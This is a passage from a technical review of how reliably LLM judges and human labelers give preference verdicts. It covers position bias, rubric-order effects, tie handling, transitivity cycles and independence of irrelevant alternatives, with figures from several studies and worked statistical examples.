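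GPT-4o-mini with the article in front is the exception, since it favored the second summary, which was farther from the article. Zhang and colleagues used a similar layout on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, and found the same lean toward the second summary. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. The counts were 794 and 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the log-odds scale used above, where negative values mean a lean toward the second slot, the estimated position effects are about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Leaving ties aside, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time.

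Flip rates also vary widely between judges on longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on pairs of texts, mostly thousands of words long. Flip rates ranged from 10.6% (Kimi-K2.6) to 78.7% (GPT-4o-mini) on creative writing, and from 21.1% (Qwen3-32B with reasoning off) to 55.6% (GPT-5.2) on medical reviews. Newer or more capable models were not reliably more consistent. The study does not report repeat rates, so an unknown part of each figure is noise.

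Older models show the widest spread. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed records in which models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. In the 27 runs from January 2025 that recorded positions, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. The first-slot share ranged from 11% to 92%, so some models strongly favored the first slot and others the second. GPT-3.5 picked the first slot 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a later run of the same task on the same day.

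It is less clear why judges fall back on position. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges do this when they cannot tell which response is better. One of their checks offers little support for this, because the summaries in flipped pairs were hardly more alike in wording than those in pairs with a stable winner. But similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, and all of their pairs were close. Other results fit the suggestion better. Judges flipped far more often when comparing how much important information the summaries kept than when comparing fluency, on which they usually called a tie.

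### Positions in a scoring rubric

Position can matter even when the judge sees only one response. Many judge prompts include a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one, and the judge picks the score whose description fits the response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multiple-choice question and tests whether the order of the scores affects which one the judge picks.

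Because a simple swap is not enough for a list of five scores, the researchers used ten orderings, consisting of the list 1 to 5 rotated one step at a time (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and the same rotations of the reversed list. Every score then appears twice in each position, so a judge that ignores position will pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives.

The test included six judges with downloadable weights. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, 27.8% to 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked the first and last about equally often. All six judges received the same prompt, so here the favored position does depend on the model.

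Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Giving them worked examples of a low and a high score reduced the effect of order by about a third. When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria matters too. Moving a criterion up or down the list shifted its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

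### What the evidence says about people

Much less evidence exists about human labelers, and the two main datasets are from 2023 and 2024. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker compared 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for 30 questions in all. On average, workers chose the answer in the same position both times on 20% of pairs. This figure counts only the more common of the two directions (favoring the first position or favoring the second), so the full flip rate is between 20% and 40%.

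Random choice would give about 25% in each direction, so the workers were not far from random. The study never repeated a pair in the same order, so its result could reflect order bias or noise. Workers with no order bias who changed 40% of their verdicts on repetition would also score 20% in each direction. Each worker saw both versions of a pair in the same session, so memory could have hidden some of the bias or noise.

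The same study tested models from 2023. GPT-4 picked whichever response came first in both orders on 17% of pairs, and whichever came second on 6%. Some small models hardly responded to content. Baize, with 7 billion parameters, picked the second response in both orders on 95% of pairs. The researchers concluded that people were less biased than most models, which was fair for the models of the time but cannot be assumed of current ones.

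The other dataset is larger but has no swaps. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five paid annotators compare each pair of chatbot responses and averaged their answers. The second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, with the rest too close to call. This 5.1-point gap could be an order effect, perhaps because annotators remember better what they read last. The researchers suggest instead that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

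The data do not show whether annotators favored second responses because of the order or because those responses were better. Annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a separate scale, and second responses scored 5.4 points higher, as one would expect if they were better. But the annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings, so order could have influenced the ratings as well. Showing a few hundred of the pairs in the opposite order would distinguish between the two explanations.

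### Averaging the two orders

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and average the verdicts, which doubles the number of queries. If position helps A and B equally, the average always favors the response with the better content. Randomizing the order and asking once requires no extra queries and also cancels the position bias over a large dataset, but each label still contains that bias.

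Averaging the two orders gets the direction of the preference right but understates its size. For example, a judge with a content preference of 1 would pick A 73% of the time if position had no effect. With a position effect of 3, it picks A 98% of the time when A is first and 12% when A is second, which averages to 55%. In Żatuchin's data, leaving out the items decided by position changed the share of wins for model-written text by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most.

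This can distort comparisons between systems when position matters more for one than for another. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of items when the model-written product description was its own, and on 26% when it was another model's. On the averaged scores, Llama appeared to favor its own descriptions 19.5 points less than those of other models. On items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favored its own by about two points.

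Averaging over both orders does not make a judge agree with people if its underlying preferences differ from theirs. Chen and colleagues averaged both orders throughout, but without a rubric or reference answer, their judges matched the human preference on only 51% to 64% of creative-writing pairs and 41% to 57% of medical-review pairs.

### Recording flips as ties

A stricter rule is to declare a winner only if the same response wins in both orders, and to call everything else a tie. This also takes two questions per pair, and it produces many ties. The judge from the opening example would pick A twice on 32% of pairs and B twice on 12%, so the other 56% would be ties.

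A wins 73% of the surviving verdicts, although the content preference is about 60%. The log-odds of A winning are 0.98 among these verdicts, exactly double the content preference of 0.49, because a verdict survives only if the same response wins two independent votes. A developer who drops the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest would therefore overstate the gap between the responses.

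The accuracy gained by keeping only the surviving verdicts depends on the judge. In creative writing tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped on 62% of pairs and was right 58% of the time across both orders. A judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so if DeepSeek-V4-Flash always named a winner, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict held. The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6, which flipped on only 10.6% of pairs, gives 57%, compared with 56% overall. Treating flips as ties would help a developer who uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash but make almost no difference with Kimi-K2.6.

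### Offering an "Equal" option

Developers can also let the judge declare a tie itself. Without that option, a judge that picks A 70% of the time might prefer one response in every pair, or it might consider half the pairs tied and still pick A in 70% of them because it has to choose. Zhang and colleagues show that developers cannot distinguish between these cases using forced-choice data, however much they collect.

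In the study by Zarei and colleagues, adding an "Equal" option reduced reversals in seven of eight settings. But judges often said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. With those cases included, disagreement between the two orders rose in six settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article in front, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but the model called another 26.4% of pairs equal in only one order.

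Adding an "Equal" option to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate from 53% to 70% with the article in front, even though the model almost never chose that option. The new wording alone changed its choices between the summaries. How often a model calls a tie also depends on its settings. GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort.

The option worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner, before comparing the two on four criteria. Compared with judging the same criteria without either change, the combination cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. That baseline was often worse than a simple forced choice of the better summary. The combination also did better than the simple forced choice in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article in front,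 disagreement rose from 28% to 36%.

Most of the consistency came from ties. Judges chose "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same summary both times on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot rather than the same summary about half the time, as would be expected from random choice. The study collected no human judgments, so we don't know whether people would also call these summaries equal.

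### Permuting a rubric

For rubrics, the equivalent of averaging over two orders is averaging the scores from several orderings. Xu and colleagues compared this with averaging the scores from asking ten times in the standard order. The averages across orderings correlated detectably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and detectably worse in none.

The gains were mostly small. The largest, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, was 0.083 on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers conclude that permuting helps mainly when a judge is strongly biased, but the gains did not closely track the strength of the bias. Gemma-3-27B had by far the strongest position effect on SummEval but gained only 0.027 there, while Qwen3.5-9B had a milder effect and gained 0.050.

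Using all ten orderings is rarely worthwhile. Three orderings gave 70% of the benefit of all ten and five gave 87%, while asking ten times in the same order gave 8%. Random orderings worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

Small changes in correlation can still change which response wins. When the judges scored four candidate responses to each prompt, switching from the standard order to the balanced average changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since a single ordering gives whole-number scores and an average gives fractions. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall lean toward either position, yet its top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. A developer who uses scores to pick the best of several responses therefore cannot assume that order is harmless because a judge has no overall lean.

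## Checking for cycles in three or more comparisons

Even if a labeler gives the same verdict in both orders on every pair, the verdicts may form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. The smallest test for a cycle uses three responses and compares A with B, B with C, and A with C. The verdicts form a cycle if each response wins once.

### Counting cycles in a round robin

With more than three responses, the usual design is a round robin, in which the labeler compares every pair. Five responses need 10 comparisons, eight need 28, and fifty need 1,225.

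1. Collect n responses to the same prompt.
2. Ask about each pair separately, either in both orders or in an order chosen at random.
3. Settle on a winner for each pair and count each response's wins, s.
4. Subtract the transitive triples from all triples:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

The formula works because every transitive triple has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a cyclic triple has none. A response with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all responses counts each transitive triple once.

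Suppose a labeler compares five responses as follows:

- A beats B, C and D.
- B beats C, D and E.
- C beats D and E.
- D beats E.
- E beats A.

The win totals of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 give 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 transitive triples. Five responses form 10 triples, so the other three are cyclic. All three cycles (A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E) come from the single verdict that E beats A. The other nine verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

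Reversing one verdict in a perfect ranking creates one cycle for every response ranked between the two being compared. Reversing a verdict between neighbors creates none, because the result is another valid ranking. A cycle count therefore misses isolated errors between neighbors and gives a lot of weight to a single error between responses far apart in the ranking.

The share of triples that are cyclic also has a maximum well below 100%. At most 5 of the 10 triples can be cyclic with five responses, and at most 20 of the 56 with eight. Labeling by coin flip makes a quarter of the triples cyclic on average in both cases.

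Presentation order also affects how many cycles appear. If the researcher always shows A before B, B before C and so on, a labeler who always picks the first option will appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking. If the order is random, the same labeler will produce as many cycles, on average, as one who chooses by flipping a coin.

### Violations that involve ties

The formula needs a winner for every pair. If the labeler can call ties, the researcher has to check each triple individually, and the labeler can be intransitive in more ways. Most commonly, the labeler ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, counts 27 possible sets of judgments for three responses when ties are allowed, of which 13 are transitive. A labeler who chooses at random between a win for either response and a tie, with equal probability,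 is therefore transitive 48% of the time, compared with 75% when ties are not allowed.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, ran the same task with and without a tie option. Online workers judged which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. There were 12 queries with 12 pages each, which gives 220 triples per query. The share of transitive triples was 96% without the tie option and 75% with it. The table breaks down the results with ties and adds the chance rates that follow from Amidei's count.

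| Ties in the triple | Possible sets of answers | Transitive sets | Transitive by chance | Transitive in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 75% | 98% |
| One | 12 | 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Two or three | 7 | 1 | 14% | 32% |
| All triples | 27 | 13 | 48% | 75% |

A triple with exactly two ties can never be transitive, so the 32% is the share of triples in that row where all three pairs were tied. The workers' decisive verdicts almost never formed a cycle.

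The different chance rates, which Amidei suggests as a possible explanation, account for only part of why judgments with ties looked so much worse. Even after a standard correction, which divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, judgments without ties still score 0.84 and those with ties 0.52.

These figures describe a pool of workers rather than individuals. The researchers combined the answers of at least three workers for each pair, and probably no single worker judged all three pairs in a triple. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study of individual consistency, in which six trained judges had no tie option and gave transitive preferences on 99% of triples.

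Researchers can also create ties by treating a probability near one half as a tie or by recording order flips as ties. Both practices can produce violations of transitivity even when the labeler's underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose a labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B 52% of the time, B over C 52%, and A over C 54%. If the researcher counts anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

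### Transitivity for probabilities

With repeated answers to each comparison, the researcher can estimate the probability of each verdict and test stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, the weak form requires A to beat C at least half the time, while the strong form requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates.

The strong form holds for any labeler who has a fixed score for each response, adds independent random noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the response with the higher total. The chance that A beats B then depends only on the score difference u(A) − u(B) and never falls as that difference grows. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The difference between A and C is therefore at least as large as either of the other two, so A beats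 C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry is one model of this kind.

Economists use the term "random utility model" for a much wider class, in which the noise can be correlated across responses or the whole ranking can change from one question to the next. These models need not satisfy even the weak form. Take a labeler who draws one of three rankings at random, with equal chances, for each question:

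- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A is above B in the first and last rankings, so A beats B two thirds of the time. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each. The majority verdicts therefore form a cycle, even though the labeler answers every question from a ranking that has no cycle.

This labeler also produces more cycles than a coin. If it draws a new ranking for each of the three questions, all three answers match the majority in 8 of 27 cases and the minority in 1 of 27. Both outcomes are cycles, so one third of triples are cyclic, compared with a quarter for coin flips. If the labeler drew one ranking and kept it for all three questions, there would be no cycles, which is another reason to ask related questions in the same session.

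A mixture of rankings still has to obey a rule, known as the triangle condition:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If A beats B in 90% of draws and B beats C in 90%, both must hold in at least 80%, so A must beat C in at least 80%. In general, the probability that A beats B plus the probability that B beats C, minus the probability that A beats C, can't exceed 1. The three rankings above reach this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. For up to five responses, if every triple meets this condition in every order, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities, but larger sets must meet further conditions.

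Neither test implies the other, as Wasson and colleagues show with two examples:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak transitivity | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | holds |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | holds | fails |

The triangle condition is hardest to meet for labelers with firm preferences. A labeler who prefers A to B 95% of the time, B to C 95% of the time and A to C 85% of the time seems to have a clear ranking, but breaks the condition because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.85 = 1.05, which is more than 1.

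### People choosing between gambles

The best-known human evidence for cycles comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. One of Tversky's sets has five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Neighboring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so someone may ignore that difference and take the larger prize. They then choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the chances for A and E differ too much to ignore, so they choose E over A. If they also ignore differences of 2/24 and 3/24, their choices match the worked example above, which has three cycles.

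Labelers could do the same with responses, for instance by ignoring small differences in accuracy and choosing the more pleasant style. Amidei warns that cycles can arise when an annotator judges some pairs on grammar and others on fluency. Amidei also considers transitivity a less suitable test of consistency when the criterion is as vague as "overall quality", which is close to what many preference labelers have to judge.

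Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober later re-examined the evidence using probabilistic models of transitive choice. If a person's majority choices form a cycle, they violate weak transitivity but may still fit a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues list this work among studies that found human choices transitive under a suitable probabilistic model. That conclusion depends on the statistics as well as the model, and researchers dispute whether one person's repeated choices are independent, which matters for tests of this kind.

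In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's gambles and two later sets. They varied the format of the odds and prizes, presented each pair in both orders, and collected 60,000 choices. They compared weak transitivity and the mixture model with a model that allowed any choice probabilities. Only 11 of these comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all for versions tuned for chat or instructions.

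This is weaker evidence of orderly preferences than it seems, because Song and colleagues combined the two presentation orders before testing. A model that always picked the gamble shown first would then choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which satisfies both forms of transitivity. Random answers would also come out near 50%.

### Cycles in model judges' verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI judges from 2023 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared responses from three chatbots in pairs. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities for each response over the four runs. They counted violations of transitivity both with and without treating averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

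| Quality of chatbots A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| A far above B, B close to C | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far above C | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when the three chatbots were close in quality, as expected if noise caused the violations. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the responses changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs, and averaging over the two orders left many of its probabilities near 50%. With the tie rule, those near-even results produced a violation in more than a fifth of triples. Without the rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer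 violations than GPT-4-Turbo on the closest triples, although it was much worse at telling responses apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed bias, such as a preference for longer responses, gave the remaining small differences a consistent direction.

Order effects also accounted for most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. On the closest triples, all three preferences stayed the same after the order swap for 217 instructions. Only one of those 217 violated transitivity, compared with 67 of the other 588.

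Non-transitive judgments matter to AlpacaEval because it ranks chatbots by how often they beat a single baseline model. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the chatbots held the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average two lists agreed on the rank of 61% of the chatbots. Yet the overall win rates contained no cycles. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Discrepancies this small can reorder closely matched chatbots. They do not prove that the judge is incoherent, because Bradley–Terry probabilities averaged over many instructions need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

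Averages over many prompts can also hide cases where a judge fails badly. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare summaries of 30 news articles from SummEval. Each article had eight summaries, and the judges saw each pair three times. The table gives the results for coherence. The "expected" column shows how many articles would have at least one cycle if cycles occurred independently across triples at the judge's average rate.

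| Judge | Cyclic triples, average | Articles with a cycle | Expected | Cyclic triples in the worst article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 of 56 |

Gupta and Kumar stress that a third to a half of articles had at least one cycle, and up to two thirds did when the judges compared fluency. But each article has 56 triples, so even if only 0.8% of triples were cyclic, about a third of articles would have a cycle. It is more informative that Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer articles than expected. Some concentration is normal, since a single reversed verdict can create up to six cycles among eight summaries. But one article had 17 cyclic triples, which is more than the 14 that coin flips would average and close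 to the maximum of 20. The judge's verdicts on that article contained no usable ranking, which can't be seen from the average rate of 4.1%.

### Testing for one ranking or several

Tests on probabilities can show whether a model's inconsistent answers are compatible with a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested the moral judgments of five models. Each model faced 12 sets of 21 comparisons between violations of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) satisfied weak transitivity, compared with the 0.24% expected from random answers. Only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

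| Model | Weak transitivity | Followed one ranking at 90% or more | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Because the probabilities came directly from the models, the failures are not sampling noise. But the weak test ignores the size of a preference, so a shift from 50.1% to 49.9% can turn a pass into a failure. Many of the rankings also depended on presentation order. In 26 of 30 comparisons between the two orders, either the ranking or the set of triples that broke transitivity changed. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

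Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong form on seven models with downloadable weights. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 characters in moral dilemmas about runaway cars, 50 US cities by population and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four prompts.

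The researchers measured how far each triple fell short of strong transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, strong transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The researchers then simulated models whose choices depended only on the difference between two items' average win rates, using the same number of answers per pair. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones.

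Changes in prompt or order did not explain the excess, which remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of prompt and order separately. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B produced an outright cycle, choosing to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

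These results rule out random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues conclude that they rule out all random utility models, but their own explanation, that each AI model draws on several rankings, is itself a random utility model in the wider sense.

To test this explanation, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings to each model's answers, allowing for some random choices. The mixture usually predicted results for unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five.

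A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values, because at least some of the differences between rankings are factual errors. On city populations, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the method found only one ranking, yet the model's typical excess shortfall was still 3.3 points.

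The same method found three rankings in people's pooled answers to the moral dilemmas. The ranking with the largest weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favored doctors and executives. Because the answers came from many people, the three rankings may reflect disagreement between individuals rather than any one person changing their mind.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

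Comparing the published violation rates doesn't show which judge is more rational, because the studies count different things. A random labeler would score very differently on each.

| Study | Reported violations | What counts | Random labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and Berberich, no ties | 4% | cyclic triples | 25% |
| Hui and Berberich, ties allowed | 25% | any violation in a triple | 52% |
| Gupta and Kumar | 0.8–4.1% | cyclic triples | 25% |
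| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7–15.3% | cycles, perhaps among "testable" triples only | 25% or 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 15.2% | sets of four or five responses with any violation | at least 62% |
| Wasson and colleagues | 40% | sets of seven options that fail weak transitivity | 99.8% |

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three verdicts at temperature 0. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls a triple "not testable" when, for example, B beats both A and C, because the verdict on A and C cannot then create a cycle. Half of a random labeler's triples would be untestable in this way, and half of the rest would be cyclic. If the researchers excluded untestable triples from the total, their rates could be about twice as high as rates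 calculated over all triples.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted a set of four or five responses as a violation if any triple in it failed. A set of four contains four triples and a set of five contains ten, so the rate per set is higher than the rate per triple. If triples failed independently, a violation rate of 15.2% for sets of four would correspond to about 4% for triples.

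The difficulty of the comparisons also differs between studies. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate rose from 4.0% to 8.5% when the chatbots were closer in quality, a larger change than some of the gaps between judges. Comparing judges within one study is safer because the prompts, responses and counting rule are usually the same. Even then, the researcher needs each judge's repeat rate to know how much of the difference is noise.

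### What lowers the rate

Averaging over both presentation orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations because it turned many of its verdicts into near-ties.

Wang and colleagues found that most violations in their data came from ties, many of which the usual procedure creates by recording every order flip as a tie. Their remedy keeps the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss, adds them up over the two orders, and picks the outcome with the largest total. For example:

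| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Total | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Under the usual procedure, A and B would tie with one win each, but the totals favor A. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the full method cut violations from 15.22% to 4.40%.

A method can reduce violations without improving verdicts. Breaking every tie alphabetically, for example, would remove many violations. Wang and colleagues report that agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose. But their measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the correct verdict has a winner, so any method that picks a winner instead of declaring a tie has an advantage on those pairs.

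Round-robin scoring leaves the judge's cycles in place but reduces their effect on a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 chatbots with one another and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. After a correction for response length, the correlation with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A round robin of 20 chatbots needs 190 matchups, compared with 19 against a fixed baseline. Matching each new chatbot mainly with opponents of similar strength gave almost the same ranking and reduces a newcomer's matchups to about log₂ of the number of chatbots already ranked.

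Repairing the verdicts had less effect. Gupta and Kumar searched for the ranking that contradicted the fewest verdicts and compared it with a ranking by number of wins. Agreement with human rankings rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. Each change came from a single pair of summarization systems swapping places.

In the one study that tested it, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before answering raised its violations on the closest triples from 68 to 153 of the 805 instructions, or from 23 to 47 without the tie rule. Yet the judge became less sensitive to order: the number of instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same after the swap rose from 217 to 301. Giving the reasoning judge a checklist of yes/no questions raised the violations further, to 177. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria,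 which may conflict with the checklist. Part of the increase from reasoning alone may come from how the researchers measured preferences. Once a judge has written an argument for one response, its probability for that response is probably close to 100%, so an average of four answers will more often equal exactly one half and count as a tie.

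## Adding or removing an option

A labeler whose pairwise verdicts are consistent may still compare A and B differently when a third response, C, appears beside them. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules this out. IIA matters whenever labelers see three or more responses at once or a developer takes pairs from a longer ranking and treats them as separate comparisons.

### Three conditions with one name

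Researchers use the name IIA, or something close to it, for three different conditions:

- Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, is the version for probabilities: constant odds between A and B on every menu.
- Contraction consistency, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is the version for definite choices: the winner from a large menu also wins from any smaller menu that contains it.
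- Arrow's condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, requires that a group's ranking of A and B depend only on how each member ranks A against B.

A test of a labeler checks Luce's axiom if the labeler answers each question many times, and Sen's condition if the labeler answers each question once. Arrow's condition applies only to the rule that combines several labelers' rankings. With three responses, a Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second. If three labelers rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6. If those two labelers instead rank B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7. No labeler changed their mind about A and B, so the Borda count caused the reversal.

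A labeler can obey Luce's axiom exactly and still break Sen's condition by chance. Suppose they pick A 60% of the time and B 40% when offered only those two, and pick A 48% of the time, B 32% and C 20% when offered all three. The odds of A to B are 1.5 to 1 on both menus. If they answer each question once, they pick A from the three and B from the pair 19% of the time (0.48 × 0.40), and B from the three and A from the pair another 19% (0.32 × 0.60). They therefore break Sen's condition 38% of the time, although C has no effect on how they compare A and B.

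### Running the test

1. Pick A and B close enough in quality that the labeler sometimes chooses each. If A always wins, a change in the odds is invisible.
2. Ask about A and B three times in each order.
3. Ask about A, B and C once in each of the six possible orders, so that C appears twice in every position. Both menus then have six answers.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 again with the same prompt and temperature. The differences between runs show how noisy the answers to each menu are.
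5. Leave out the choices of C and compare the odds of A to B on the two menus.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, used a similar design and corrected it for noise. They measured L, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), twice for each menu and calculated

(change in L when C joins)² − ½ [(difference between runs with C)² + (difference between runs without C)²].

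If the noise is independent from run to run, this averages to the square of the true shift, which is zero when C has no effect.

Detecting a moderate effect takes many answers. If C gets 30% of the choices when it is offered, a researcher needs about 470 answers per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in A's share of the choices that go to A or B. A model can supply that many, but with people, the researcher has to spread the test over many labelers or many sets of responses.

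### Constant odds and regularity

Suppose a labeler picks A over B 60% of the time. The table shows what Luce's axiom predicts if C is added and the labeler picks it 30% of the time, along with two results that would violate the axiom.

| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| C joins, Luce's prediction | 42% | 28% | 30% | 1.5 |
| C joins and takes mostly from A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.0 |
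| C joins and B gains | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 |

The choices in the last row also break regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen. B's share of choices rose from 40% to 50% when C was added. No random utility model allows this, even if the labeler draws a new ranking for every question. Every ranking that puts B first among the three also puts B above A, so B can't be chosen more often from the three than from the pair.

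A random utility model can produce the 35-35-30 result. The labeler could rank A first 35% of the time, B first 35%, C first with A second 25%, and C first with B second 5%. A then ranks above B 60% of the time (35% + 25%), as it did when the labeler compared only A and B.

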